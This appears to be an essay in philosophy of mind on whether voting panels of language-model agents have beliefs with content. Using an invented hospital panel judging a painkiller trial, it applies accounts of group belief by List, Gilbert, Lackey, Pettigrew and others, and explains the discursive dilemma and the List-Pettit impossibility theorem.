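# Can Groups of Language-Model Agents That Vote on Claims Have Beliefs With Content?

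## What voting language-model systems are, and what the question asks

Some artificial-intelligence systems answer yes-or-no questions by having several language-model agents vote and reporting the result. Organisations use such groups to verify facts, review code and screen decisions, as Li and Hai describe in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026). We might naturally say that the system "believes" the answer it reported. Philosophers have long asked whether a group can believe anything, and what makes a belief about one thing rather than another. They mostly had courts, committees and companies in mind, so applying their arguments to groups of language-model agents takes extra steps that need their own defence.

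### From a model to a panel

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. To produce an answer, the surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's weights and context determine the probabilities. The weights are a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. The context is all the text the model receives in a run, including instructions, documents, the question and any part of the answer already written.

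A language-model agent is a language model run with its own instructions, its own context and sometimes tools such as a search engine, so that it can answer or act. Several agents can share one set of weights. *Stream of Belief* (Yao, Dong and Du, 2026) makes four agents from one model by giving each a different one-sentence persona, such as "You are skeptical and try to rule out wrong options." Without some such difference, agents can be hard to tell apart. When *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) gave 48 agents the same model and the same role, all 48 received identical messages and started from the same answer. Agents can also differ because of the order of their documents or because tokens are picked partly by chance, which engineers adjust with a setting called temperature. Li and Hai even count each pairing of a model with one sampling run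 as an agent.

Call a group of agents a panel when a fixed rule combines their votes on claims, and call each agent in it a member. Suppose a hospital team wants to know whether it can lean on a published trial of a new painkiller. This panel is invented, but people already try out language models on such work: Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, tested four of them on judging how far flaws in a trial's design might distort its result. The invented panel works like this:

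1. The software builds three contexts. Each contains the trial report and the claim "The trial's result is reliable." The instructions differ: one agent is to check the statistics, another the assignment of patients to treatments, and the last is to look for grounds to reject the result.
2. Each agent produces some reasoning and then "yes" or "no". The software records that word as the member's vote. Say the votes are yes, yes and no.
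3. An aggregation rule, the procedure that turns votes into an answer, produces the panel's verdict. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no. Majority rule for three members gives the verdict "yes" exactly when v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 2. The sum here is 2, so the verdict is yes.
4. The software stores the verdict or acts on it. It might write "trial 17: reliable" to a database, paste that sentence into the context of another agent that drafts treatment advice, or add the trial to a review with no human looking on.

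"Read", "check" and "vote" are convenient words for text going in and tokens coming out. They leave open whether an agent understands anything.

A recorded vote can contain very little information. In the prompts that *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) reproduces, each agent gets a numbered list of solutions and must reply with only a number. Designers can also choose among many voting rules. Li and Hai study every rule of the form "accept if at least *k* of *n* members approve", from a single approval up to unanimity, and show that the best *k* rises when wrongly accepting something does more harm. *SLMJury* (2026) uses three judges, and the verdict is "undefined" if neither "correct" nor "incorrect" gets two votes. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes rules that give more weight to confident members. A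 panel usually votes on more than one claim. The full set of claims, with their negations, is its agenda, and majority verdicts across an agenda can contradict each other even when each member's votes are consistent.

Panels also vary in make-up and procedure. Some consist of copies of one model. In one procedure from *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the same judge answers five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and the majority verdict stands. Other panels mix different models, which may disagree considerably. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* cites agreement scores between 0.42 and 0.73 for models that sorted the same medical abstracts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some systems let members discuss before they vote. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*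 (2026), three agents judge a claim separately, see one another's arguments and may then change their verdicts. Some systems also hand the votes to one more agent that writes the conclusion. In *Sherlock* (2025), such an agent is prompted to state the answer that most of the others gave, so a language model counts the votes and could in principle miscount.

### Belief, content and acceptance

To believe something, in the sense philosophers use, is to take it to be true, which requires neither deep conviction nor conscious thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as one example the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) describe Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is beer in the fridge. Evidence typically produces such a belief (perhaps she saw the bottles that morning). She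 can reason from it, concluding that she needn't go to the shop, and together with what she wants, it moves her to act. A workable definition of a belief is therefore a state that represents something as true and guides inference and action accordingly. Philosophers disagree about borderline cases, and some argue from clinical delusions, which hardly respond to evidence, that responding to evidence isn't essential to belief.

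A belief is about something and represents it as being a certain way. This is the belief's content, and it determines the conditions under which the belief is true. Sydney's belief has the content *there is beer in the fridge*, so it is false if her flatmate drank the last beer. Other attitudes can share that content: the flatmate may hope or doubt that there is beer in the fridge. Sentences have content too, and "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" have the same content.

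Acceptance is treating a claim as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. A scientist may build years of work on a theory without thinking it literally true. A person can also believe a claim without accepting it. Someone about to climb a ladder may be quite sure it is stable but still refuse to rely on that until they have shaken it, because a fall would be bad. Acceptance is more a matter of choice than belief is, and institutions often accept claims in this sense.

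Engineers who write about groups of agents often mean none of these things by "belief". Yao and colleagues are a clear case. Normally the software picks one token at each step. In their method it takes an average over the candidates instead, using the embedding of each token, which is the list of numbers that stands for the token inside the model. If the model gives option A a probability of 0.55, B 0.30 and C 0.15, then the next input is

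z = 0.55 E[A] + 0.30 E[B] + 0.15 E[C],

where E[A] is the embedding of A. A block of 384 such averages is what they call an agent's belief. The agents exchange their blocks and recompute them over several rounds, and the method seeks a "collective belief state" in which further exchange changes nothing that matters. In one of their examples four agents reached such a state with three of them answering "yes" and one "no". The majority answer was yes. But did the group believe yes? The mathematics defines a stable joint state, and this one includes a dissenter. Whether the group as a whole takes the answer to be true is something the definition doesn't address, and for the engineering it doesn't have to.

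Other papers use "belief" for other quantities. Savcisens and colleagues treat a belief as the probability that the model's next token is the label "correct", "incorrect" or "neither", and consensus as the share of agents with the most common label. Deng, Pei and colleagues (*Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks*, 2025) say that voting schemes overlook "system-internal beliefs", meaning the probability with which each agent generates its own answer. A reader needs to know what the researchers computed before drawing any conclusion about minds from the phrase "collective belief" in this literature.

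### The attitude question and the content question

The attitude question is whether any state of the panel plays the role of a belief. In the painkiller example, one candidate is the stored line "trial 17: reliable", which is important if believing means having a suitable representation in memory. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses agents that already store memories this way, as text files of English sentences about what they have observed and what they want. Another candidate is the whole pattern of what the panel would answer and do in various circumstances, which could exist even if the software deleted every verdict after printing it. Either way, we test the state's role by asking whether the verdict changes when new evidence about the trial comes in, whether the panel uses it to reach other verdicts, and whether anything the panel does depends on it.

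The content question is what makes such a state, assuming the panel has one, about *this trial* and about *reliability*. Suppose the members vote yes whenever a report is tidy, long and full of confidence intervals, as reports of reliable trials often are. Then "reliable" and "well written up" might fit the panel's verdicts so far equally well, and we need to know what settles which of them a verdict means, if anything does. One reply is that the word "reliable" already has a meaning in English. On this reply, the verdict has inherited content, which it has only because the words used, or the members' votes, already have it. Whether inherited content is enough for the panel to have a belief of its own is part of the dispute.

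A thermostat shows how a system can do fairly well on the attitude question and badly on the content question. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. The room's temperature causes these states and they control the furnace, so they do a small part of a belief's job. McCarthy added that we need not credit the thermostat with the concept "too cold", since the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *True Believers* that the same mechanism, unchanged inside, would regulate something else if connected to different equipment, so very little about the device makes its state concern rooms or heat. Not everyone grants the thermostat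 even the attitude. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* justifies talk of what an animal wants and thinks by its ability to unify behaviour that no single physical explanation covers, but one simple mechanism explains everything a thermostat does.

Imagine three doctors who have to rule on the painkiller trial but are too tired to read the report. Each tosses a coin, and by two heads to one they record in the minutes that the trial's result is reliable. The sentence has definite content, since anyone who reads English knows which trial it concerns and what would make it false. But the attitude of belief is missing, because no evidence about the trial affected the outcome and, we may suppose, none of the doctors takes the sentence to be true or will rely on it in other reasoning. If the hospital has a policy of acting on whatever the committee records, then the hospital *accepts* that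 the trial is reliable, and a patient may get the painkiller as a result, but this acceptance does not amount to anyone believing it.

### Why the answer matters

The answers to the two questions determine how a reader should interpret the sentence "the system believes the trial is reliable". It may only mean that two out of three members voted yes. If so, it makes sense to ask how many members there were and how much they had in common, because members built from similar models may repeat the same mistakes. For example, *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications* reports how eleven models answered "agree" or "disagree" to 31 clinical statements. It notes that several of the models shared ancestry or training text, and so does not count the eleven as independent samples.

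If the sentence reports a real belief that the trial is reliable, the system should tend to draw on the trial when someone asks about dosage, usually give the same answer to a reworded question, and give up the verdict when the journal retracts the paper. A tally of votes doesn't guarantee that the system will do any of this.

Better answers don't settle whether a group has beliefs either. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), majority voting raised one small model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 72% to 77%, and most of the benefit credited to debate among agents came from voting. Discussion can also make answers worse. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) studied groups of agents that can settle on a wrong answer even when most of them start out right. These findings are about collective intelligence, or how well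 groups solve problems, which *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) separates from the question of when several individuals make up a single agent.

The remaining issue is how many believers there are. With three members, there might be three believers, none, or a fourth, the panel itself. There might be just one, if the panel believes something and its members are too simple to believe anything. A similar puzzle arises for human groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) points out that two people who each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow do not thereby intend to visit it together, even if each knows of the other's plan. Something more than the sum of individual attitudes seems necessary, yet many philosophers resist adding a further mind beyond those of the people involved. Whether the panel is itself a believer affects who was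 mistaken if the painkiller trial turns out to be fraudulent. If the verdict was only a count, two members voted wrongly and their votes were counted correctly. If the panel was also a believer, it was mistaken too, and it might remain mistaken after the engineers had replaced all three members.

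## What it means for a group to believe something

The sentence "the panel believes the painkiller trial is reliable" may be about the three members or about the panel itself. Christian List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014), distinguishes three things such a sentence can mean. Like most philosophers who write on group belief, he had human groups in mind, and applying their work to the painkiller panel goes beyond what they argued.

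### Aggregate, common and corporate attitudes

An aggregate attitude summarizes the members' attitudes using some rule or statistic. Under majority rule, a group believes a claim in aggregate exactly when most of its members believe it. The painkiller panel voted yes, yes and no, so it has an aggregate belief that the trial is reliable, if the votes express beliefs. Under a unanimity rule it has no such belief, and List says there is no fact about what a group believes in aggregate until we choose a rule. The group needn't do anything together or think of itself as a group, so we can ascribe aggregate beliefs to a generation of teenagers. The hospital's software may store the panel's verdict and act on it, but for List this is a further fact about the institution, separate from the aggregate belief.

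A group has a common attitude when every member holds it, every member believes that the others hold it, every member believes that the others believe that everyone holds it, and so on. Such attitudes help people coordinate. List uses the example of two generals who will each attack only if sure that the other will too, and who can communicate only by a messenger who may be captured. Each confirmation needs a further confirmation, so no number of messages is enough. A public ceremony creates common belief easily, because everyone sees everyone else watching. The painkiller panel has no common belief that the trial is reliable, because one member voted no and each member worked in its own context without access to the other votes. Members that all read one shared transcript would come closer to having a common belief.

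A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent in its own right. List defines an agent as a system with beliefs about its environment, goals for that environment, and a capacity to pursue the goals in line with the beliefs. The United States Supreme Court plausibly qualifies, but the people who happen to be in Times Square do not. Members need not share a corporate belief or even know of it. A state, for example, can act on intelligence that most of its citizens have never thought about. We generally cannot infer a group's corporate belief on a claim from the votes on that claim alone, because an agent has to be reasonably consistent and majority verdicts may be inconsistent with one another (the "discursive dilemma"). List also puts the burden of proof on whoever says that a group is an agent, because we presume agency in human beings, even when they behave oddly, but not in groups.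 The fact that a panel produces verdicts is therefore weak evidence that it has corporate beliefs.

### Four accounts of group belief

The simplest account is the summative one, on which a group believes that *p* if and only if all or most of its members believe that *p*. Philosophers usually trace it to Anthony Quinton, who thought any other talk of group minds was metaphor.

Margaret Gilbert has attacked this account since *Modelling collective belief* (1987). Deborah Tollefsen goes through the main counterexamples in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*. Suppose every member of a philosophy department thinks that eating meat is immoral, but nobody dares say so. It seems wrong to say that the department believes it. Requiring the members to know of each other's belief doesn't seem to be enough. Suppose a company's dress-code committee and telephone committee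 happen to have the same members, all of whom openly think spandex is unsuitable for the office. Plausibly the dress-code committee believes this and the telephone committee doesn't. The same problem can arise in software, which can call the same three agents as two different panels.

The summative account may also demand too much. In Gilbert and Pilchman's *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, Joe remarks that it's a lovely day in order to be pleasant, and Karen agrees in order to be agreeable. When Fred grumbles about the weather, Karen answers, "We think it's a lovely day!" She seems to be right whatever she and Joe privately think. Aguisoul resists this kind of argument, and accepts that the committees and governments in the standard counterexamples have beliefs but holds that these are majority beliefs.

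Gilbert holds that a group believes that *p* if and only if its members are jointly committed to believe that *p* as a body. The commitment takes effect once every member has openly expressed readiness to take part, and no member can then cancel it alone. Members need not believe *p* personally, but if one flatly denies it while speaking as a member, the others are entitled to rebuke her. She can avoid the rebuke by starting with "Personally, I think...".

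Jennifer Lackey objects with a case about the tobacco company Philip Morris. Suppose its directors all believe that cigarette smoke contains carcinogens, but jointly adopt the opposite as the company's view for the sake of profit. On Gilbert's account, the company now believes its own denial, so it isn't lying when it publishes it. According to an article from Oxford University Press, a good account must be able to distinguish a group that states its belief from one that lies. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, replies that the company could in some sense believe the denial and still be liable for the harm. He compares the company to a person who sees the start of a message warning that one bottle in the fridge contains white spirit, doesn't open the message, and pours a guest a drink anyway. Designers who showed a panel only the favourable reports would be in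 a similar position.

On Lackey's account, a group believes that *p* if and only if a significant percentage of its members believe that *p* and the combined bases of their beliefs are not substantively incoherent. The second condition separates her account from Quinton's. It excludes groups whose members agree on a conclusion for reasons that cannot all be true.

On the functional account, which List developed with Philip Pettit, a group believes that *p* if its states are related to one another and to its actions in a way that makes it an agent, and one of those states plays the role of a belief that *p*. Pettigrew gives the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where committees process evidence and pass their conclusions to other committees until the organisation publishes a report. We can point to the states that serve as its evidence, its intermediate beliefs and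 its actions. He distinguishes this from an interpretivist account, which only requires that ascribing the belief best explains and predicts what the group does. A university's pay and promotion system might be best explained by a belief that women's labour is worth less than men's, although nobody there believes it and no state of the university plays the role of that belief.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compares organised groups with AI systems. Both are non-human and can represent how things are, have goals, and act on those representations and goals. He suggests that we can see group agency as a special case of artificial intelligence. His argument that group agents are real has two premises: we cannot explain the behaviour of some organised groups without treating them as agents, and if we need a property to explain something's behaviour, we have a provisional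 reason to think it has that property. The first premise is plausible for firms and states but doubtful for the painkiller panel, since anyone who knows the three votes and the majority rule can predict the verdict without crediting the panel with goals. A panel is both a group and an AI system, but List's comparison doesn't show that it is an agent, because many groups and many AI systems are not.

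### The ambiguity of "the group believes"

Pettigrew thinks most of these accounts describe something real, and that it is a mistake to look for a single meaning of group belief. He builds on List's distinction but finds many more senses within the aggregate and corporate kinds. One of his cases concerns the level at which we add up the members' attitudes.

A factory has 100 people checking whether a batch of pencil sharpeners is safe. They all watch the machinery perform the same 100 tests. Let *p* be the claim that the batch is safe and *qᵢ* the claim that it passed test *i*. Every tester believes

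p ↔ (q₁ & q₂ & … & q₁₀₀).

Tester 1 forms no belief about test 1 but believes that the batch passed all the others. Tester 2 does the same for test 2, and so on. So none of the 100 testers believes that the batch is safe, and on the summative account neither does the group. But for each test, 99 of the 100 testers believe that the batch passed. If we count the beliefs about each test first and then draw the conclusion, the group believes that the batch is safe, which Pettigrew thinks is the right answer.

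A panel of 100 agents could produce the same pattern. All 100 might vote no on whether the batch was safe, while voting 99 to 1 for yes on each separate test. However, the case is persuasive partly because all the testers watched all the tests, and designers often divide documents among agents. If only agent 37 had the record of test 37 and it voted no, the 99 yes votes would be very little evidence. Yes-or-no votes also don't show whether a member rejects a claim or has no view on it. Pettigrew thinks this difference can matter. He would be inclined to say "Russia believed Rasputin was evil" if 70% of Russians in 1916 thought so and the rest had no opinion, but not if the rest thought him good.

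Pettigrew's second case supports the opposite conclusion. Half the scientists in a field believe that theory T₁ is simpler than its rival T₂, that T₂ explains more, and that simplicity always matters more. The other half believe that T₂ is simpler, that T₁ explains more, and that explanatory power always matters more. So all of them believe T₁. On Lackey's account, the community does not believe T₁, because the two sets of reasons contradict each other at every point. Pettigrew says it plainly does, because the belief explains why the community funds research that matters only if T₁ is true and hires people with the mathematics T₁ requires.

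Lackey's defence is that a belief with such bases cannot figure coherently in group deliberation or be rationally evaluated. If new evidence showed that T₁ was even simpler than people had thought but explained less, half the scientists would have more reason to believe it and half would have less. To decide what should happen to the group's belief, Pettigrew suggests checking how often the group has been right when its members split over the reasons in this way. He isn't committed to this theory of justification and only wants to show that the question can have an answer even when the group's reasons are incoherent. Such a record would be hard to compile for scientific communities. His suggestion is more practical for a panel of language-model agents, because engineers can run the panel on thousands of questions with known answers.

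The sentence is also ambiguous about whom it covers ("Russia" may mean all Russians or a few negotiators) and how many of them must agree. Pettigrew also argues that some corporate beliefs do not require an agent. Suppose every juror thinks a defendant is guilty because of evidence that the judge has ruled inadmissible, and would think him innocent without it. They follow the judge's instructions and acquit. Pettigrew thinks we can correctly say that the jury believes the defendant is innocent, although no majority of jurors believes this, and the jury does too little, and uses its evidence too oddly, to count as an agent. That description is true because of the rules by which juries reach their views.

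He adds the example of a hiring committee whose three members rank four candidates. All three rank Caleb third, but each of the other candidates is somebody's last choice, so after discussion the committee presents Caleb as the best. The committee believes that Caleb is the best candidate, although no member does. But if the official rule had been to add up the ranks and choose the lowest total, Agnes would have won with 6 to Caleb's 9. The committee would then believe that Agnes is the best by its official rule, and that Caleb is the best by the procedure it actually followed.

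This sense of belief fits many panels better than List's corporate sense, since those panels only issue verdicts. Under the painkiller panel's own rule, two yes votes make "reliable" the panel's view. But if the hospital's rules only count recorded votes, the committee of doctors who tossed coins would also believe that the trial is reliable. A belief in this sense needs no link to evidence or to later inference, and those links are a large part of why anyone would care what a panel believes.

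Pettigrew concludes that we should stop saying "the group believes", at least where misunderstanding is likely, because even honest and well-informed speakers can mislead people with it. For example, someone who says "The LGBT+ community believes that marriage equality is a priority" may mean that most members think so, while the listener imagines an organisation with official spokespeople. An engineer who tells a doctor what "the system believes" risks the same confusion, and could instead say "two of the three agents voted yes", which is hardly longer. Pettigrew's advice about wording is good, but it doesn't show that groups have no beliefs, since an ambiguous sentence can be true in several of its senses.

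### The objection that groups only accept

Brad Wray argues that groups accept claims without believing them. His argument in *Collective belief and acceptance* (2001), together with Tollefsen's summary of how he separates the two attitudes, comes to this:

1. Belief is involuntary, while acceptance is voluntary and often results from considering one's goals.
2. A group adopts the attitudes that Gilbert calls collective beliefs as a means to its goals.
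3. So those attitudes are acceptances.

Wray adds that if we call a group's views beliefs, groups will often look irrational, because they will seem to change their minds for reasons unrelated to the truth.

Tollefsen questions the first premise. Even if human beings can't believe at will, that may be a fact about human psychology rather than about belief itself, so a group might be able to. Gilbert, in *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002) and elsewhere, objects that Wray takes a concept philosophers developed for individuals and faults groups for not fitting it. Gilbert and Pilchman recommend following Plato, who studied justice in the city and justice in the person separately and expected them to have something in common. The objection is fair, but anyone who says that group belief lacks several features of individual belief still needs to explain why both are belief.

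The second premise fits a voting panel less well than it fits Gilbert's committees. Nobody on the painkiller panel decides to adopt "reliable" because it would be useful; the rule determines the verdict from the votes. If the votes depend only on evidence about the trial, the verdict is as involuntary as Sydney's belief about the beer. But goals can influence the choice of rule. A designer who requires more approvals because a wrong yes would do more harm is acting like the climber with the ladder, and a verdict under that rule looks more like acceptance. This isn't decisive, though, because stakes also affect whether we say that an individual believes something. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a nurse is 70% confident that a patient is fit for surgery. It's fine to tell a curious friend that the nurse believes the patient is fit, but wrong to tell the surgeon that.

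Wray also treats belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, as did the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who thought that organisations can't have such feelings. According to Gilbert and Pilchman, Raimo Tuomela objects to Cohen that the supposed feeling is little more than the thought that the claim is true, and Leslie Stevenson objects that a widow may feel that her husband is in the house while knowing that he is dead. So a feeling of truth may not be what makes a state a belief, but a more careful argument from consciousness does not depend on such feelings.

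### The objection from consciousness

Overgaard and Salice (2019), in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, address philosophers who say that groups literally have beliefs but no conscious experience. Their argument has four premises:

1. To believe a claim is to take it to be true.
2. Anyone who takes a claim to be true is disposed to judge consciously that it is true, given suitable conditions such as being awake, unconfused and considering the question.
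3. The believer must have this disposition, and it isn't enough that some part of the believer has it.
4. Groups have no consciousness of their own.

It follows that groups have no beliefs. Opponents of this conclusion grant the fourth premise, and the first is close to a definition. Most of the dispute is about the second.

Overgaard and Salice defend this view partly by ruling out other accounts of what taking a claim to be true consists in. A readiness to draw inferences from the claim isn't enough, because someone who assumes a claim in order to refute it also draws inferences from it. A readiness to act on the claim isn't enough either. A military commander without reliable information may assume that the enemy has taken a nearby hill and give all the orders a believer would give, while having no settled view. Overgaard and Salice also appeal to intuition. If a person who is alert and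 whose memory works thinks carefully about whether *p*, and *p* still never seems true to her, surely she doesn't believe it. English speakers plausibly have states that represent rules of grammar and help produce their judgments about sentences, but most of them don't believe those rules, which they couldn't recognise as true without working them out.

A defender of the functional account could answer that the elimination argument tests inference and action separately. The commander chose his assumption because he had to act, and he would drop it once the battle was over. Beliefs typically arise from evidence and persist when purposes change, so the whole pattern may distinguish believing from assuming even though neither inference nor action does so alone. This reply weakens the elimination argument but doesn't answer the appeal to intuition.

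Gilbert's defenders might say that group belief is a different kind of belief, with weaker requirements. Overgaard and Salice answer with a dilemma. If those requirements are enough for a group to believe something, they should be enough for a person, unless there is a relevant difference. But then the states that represent grammatical rules may count as beliefs. If we deny that they do, we need a reason to hold people to a higher standard than groups. The fact that a group's members are conscious doesn't help either. If a man were made partly of tiny people, and some of them could consciously judge a claim that he could not, the belief would be theirs and not his.

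The most important reply uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between two kinds of consciousness. Phenomenally conscious states, such as pain, feel a certain way to whoever has them. A state is access-conscious if its content is freely available for reasoning and controlling action. Perhaps belief requires only access consciousness, which groups can have without any felt experience. List has said that group agents can certainly have it. The painkiller verdict may seem to be access-conscious in a modest way, if any part of the system can retrieve it from the database and use it.

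Overgaard and Salice give two answers. First, they doubt that anything without experience could have access consciousness, because the two might turn out to be identical or access might depend on experience. Block himself thinks that creatures without experience also lack access consciousness. They admit that this answer rests on intuition. Second, they argue that a belief can be available without being consciously accessed. Jack's belief that penguins live at the South Pole may be ready for use while he is looking for beer and not thinking about penguins. Adding a further state that represents this belief doesn't help if that state is also merely ready for use. They conclude that experience is the missing element, though they concede that they haven't excluded every alternative.

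The second answer overlooks the difference between keeping content ready and using it. When the software pastes "trial 17: reliable" into the drafting agent's context and the agent writes advice based on it, the system has used the content. Overgaard and Salice would say that no conscious judgment has happened, and that is true if conscious judgment requires experience. But the two sides disagree about whether belief needs that kind of judgment. The argument is therefore strongest for readers who already find it absurd that something could take a claim to be true without the claim ever consciously seeming true to it. Such readers should apply the same standard to each member of the panel. Overgaard and Salice also allow that groups may have states that represent the world and guide behaviour but are not beliefs. Attributing such states to a panel may be enough to predict what it will do.

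### Between a sum and an agent

Luke Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, describes a kind of group belief that falls between List's corporate beliefs, which require a great deal of a group, and his aggregate beliefs, which require very little. In Roelofs's account, people jointly believe a claim if all or nearly all of them believe it and they are disposed to act on it together. This means that whenever they jointly want some outcome, and the claim implies that a joint action would achieve it, they tend to form a joint intention to do that action.

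Roelofs calls whatever makes this second condition true "corporality", and finds at least three ingredients by looking at how joint action fails. In one example, five soldiers all want to capture a bunker, and each has separately learned of a weak spot that a few attackers could exploit together. Their communications are down, so none of them knows that the others know, and nobody attacks. The first ingredient is therefore an openly shared belief. The others are an ability to settle on compatible plans and enough motivation for each person to do their share.

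Roelofs calls a group with plenty of corporality and agreement, such as a close-knit village of a hundred people, quasi-agential. Its joint beliefs and desires explain what it does, but it has no general tendency to remove contradictions among them. On topics where the members disagree, it has no joint belief either way. Lowering the standard for joint belief from unanimity to a majority gives the group more beliefs but makes contradictions more likely.

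Teams of agents that carry out long tasks together may fit this description better than panels that only vote. Three agents might all classify the painkiller trial as reliable, see in a shared log that the others do too, and divide up the work of writing a review that relies on it. Their instructions could serve the same purpose as rewards and penalties among people. The original painkiller panel has no joint task after the vote, and its members don't know how the others voted.

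### What a panel would need

The accounts ask for quite different things from someone who wants to build a panel that believes its verdicts.

- On the summative account, most members must believe the claim, so everything depends on whether a member's vote expresses a belief. Better counting can't make up for members that believe nothing.
- Gilbert's account requires members that openly commit themselves to uphold the claim as a body. The painkiller panel's separate contexts rule this out. A designer could keep the agents running, show them the verdict, and instruct them to defend it and to challenge any member that departs from it. Whether that is commitment or only resembles it depends on whether such agents can bind themselves at all. If the hospital's doctors jointly commit themselves to the verdicts, the group that believes is the doctors.
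- On Lackey's account, the members who believe the claim also need compatible grounds. Suppose one agent votes yes because the trial hid from doctors which treatment the next patient would get, and another because the trial openly alternated the treatments, which it considers good enough. Their grounds contradict each other. Software could look for such conflicts, but only if the reasoning that the agents write down reports the real grounds of their votes.
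- List and Pettit's account requires a system with goals, such as keeping unreliable trials out of treatment advice. Its verdicts would also have to do the job of beliefs, which experiments can check. The believer would then probably be the whole system, including the database and the software that acts on it, and not the three voters alone.
- For a corporate belief without agency, in Pettigrew's sense, a rule that settles what counts as the panel's view is enough. The painkiller panel already has one.
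- On Roelofs's account, the members need to agree, to know that they agree, and to have something to do together.
- If Overgaard and Salice are right, the panel itself must be able to judge consciously that the trial is reliable. Conscious members would not be enough, and nobody knows of a voting rule that would make a panel conscious.

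## Whether votes can add up to a consistent set of beliefs

When a panel votes on several linked claims, its majority verdicts may contradict each other. This is a serious problem for the view that the panel believes its verdicts, because contradictory states are poor guides to inference and action.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the hospital's panel turns to a second painkiller trial and votes on three linked claims:

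- P: the trial was randomised (chance decided which patients got which treatment).
- P→R: if the trial was randomised, its result is reliable.
- R: its result is reliable.

The panel follows logicians in counting P→R as false only when P is true and R is false. Agent A finds nothing wrong with the trial. Agent B thinks the trial was randomised but too many patients dropped out for the result to be reliable, so it rejects P→R and R. Agent C accepts that a randomised trial of this kind would be reliable, but it thinks the doctors alternated the treatments instead, so it rejects P and R.

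| | P | P→R | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent's ballot (its votes on all three claims) is consistent. But the majority verdicts are that the trial was randomised, that it is reliable if randomised, and that it isn't reliable. An agent that drafted treatment advice from the first two verdicts would recommend relying on the trial, and an agent that saw only the third would not.

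This is an instance of the discursive dilemma. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) traces recent interest in the dilemma to work by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager on courts with several judges. In their example, a defendant is liable only if there was a contract and the defendant broke it. Two of three judges think there was a contract, and two think the defendant did what the contract would have forbidden, but only one judge thinks both.

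The contradiction arises because different majorities support P and P→R, and only agent A belongs to both. According to List, majority voting can produce a contradiction whenever the agenda includes three or more claims that are inconsistent together but consistent if any one is removed. If contradictions never involve more than two claims, majority voting can't produce one, because any two majorities share a member, who would have to accept both claims.

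It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. The four consistent ballots on these claims are the three in the table and "no, yes, yes". If three members each picked one at random, the contradiction would arise in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9% of the time. Real members don't vote at random, and copies of one model would probably agree more often than this. There seem to be no published experiments from 2025 or 2026 in which groups of language models vote on logically linked claims and contradictory majorities are counted, though one would be easy to run.

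The problem also arises for earlier kinds of artificial agents, to which Slavkovik (2016) applied the theory in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*. One of her examples is software that should recommend a *Lord of the Rings* film only if the user is over thirteen, has watched two other fantasy films and hasn't expressed dislike of the books. The software may get information on these points from sources that disagree.

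### The impossibility theorem

It is natural to hope that some cleverer rule would avoid the problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that no rule can meet all of the following conditions:

- *Universal domain.* The rule gives verdicts for every possible combination of ballots, provided that each ballot is complete, consistent and deductively closed in the senses below.
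- *Anonymity.* If members exchange ballots, the verdicts stay the same.
- *Systematicity.* The verdict on each claim depends only on the votes on that claim, and it depends on them in the same way for every claim, including negations.
- *Completeness.* For every claim on the agenda, the panel accepts either the claim or its negation.
- *Consistency.* The panel never accepts both a claim and its negation.
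- *Deductive closure.* The panel accepts every claim on the agenda that follows logically from claims it accepts.

The theorem assumes at least two members and an agenda that includes two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the negations of all three. List adds that a conditional such as P→R can replace the claim that both are true. The majority verdicts on the second trial satisfy the consistency condition, which is weak. They fail deductive closure because they include P and P→R, which together entail R, but do not include R.

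For the three agents in the table, the proof is short:

1. By anonymity and systematicity, whether the panel accepts a claim depends only on how many votes it has.
2. P, P→R and not-R have two votes each. Their opposites, not-P, not-(P→R) and R, have one each.
3. By completeness and consistency, the panel accepts exactly one of P and not-P. So it either accepts claims with two votes and rejects claims with one, or does the reverse.
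4. If it accepts claims with two votes, it accepts P, P→R and not-R. The first two entail R, which contradicts not-R.
5. If it accepts claims with one vote, it accepts not-P and not-(P→R). But not-(P→R) is true only if P is true, which contradicts not-P.

Universal domain doesn't allow the rule to refuse these ballots, so no rule meets every condition.

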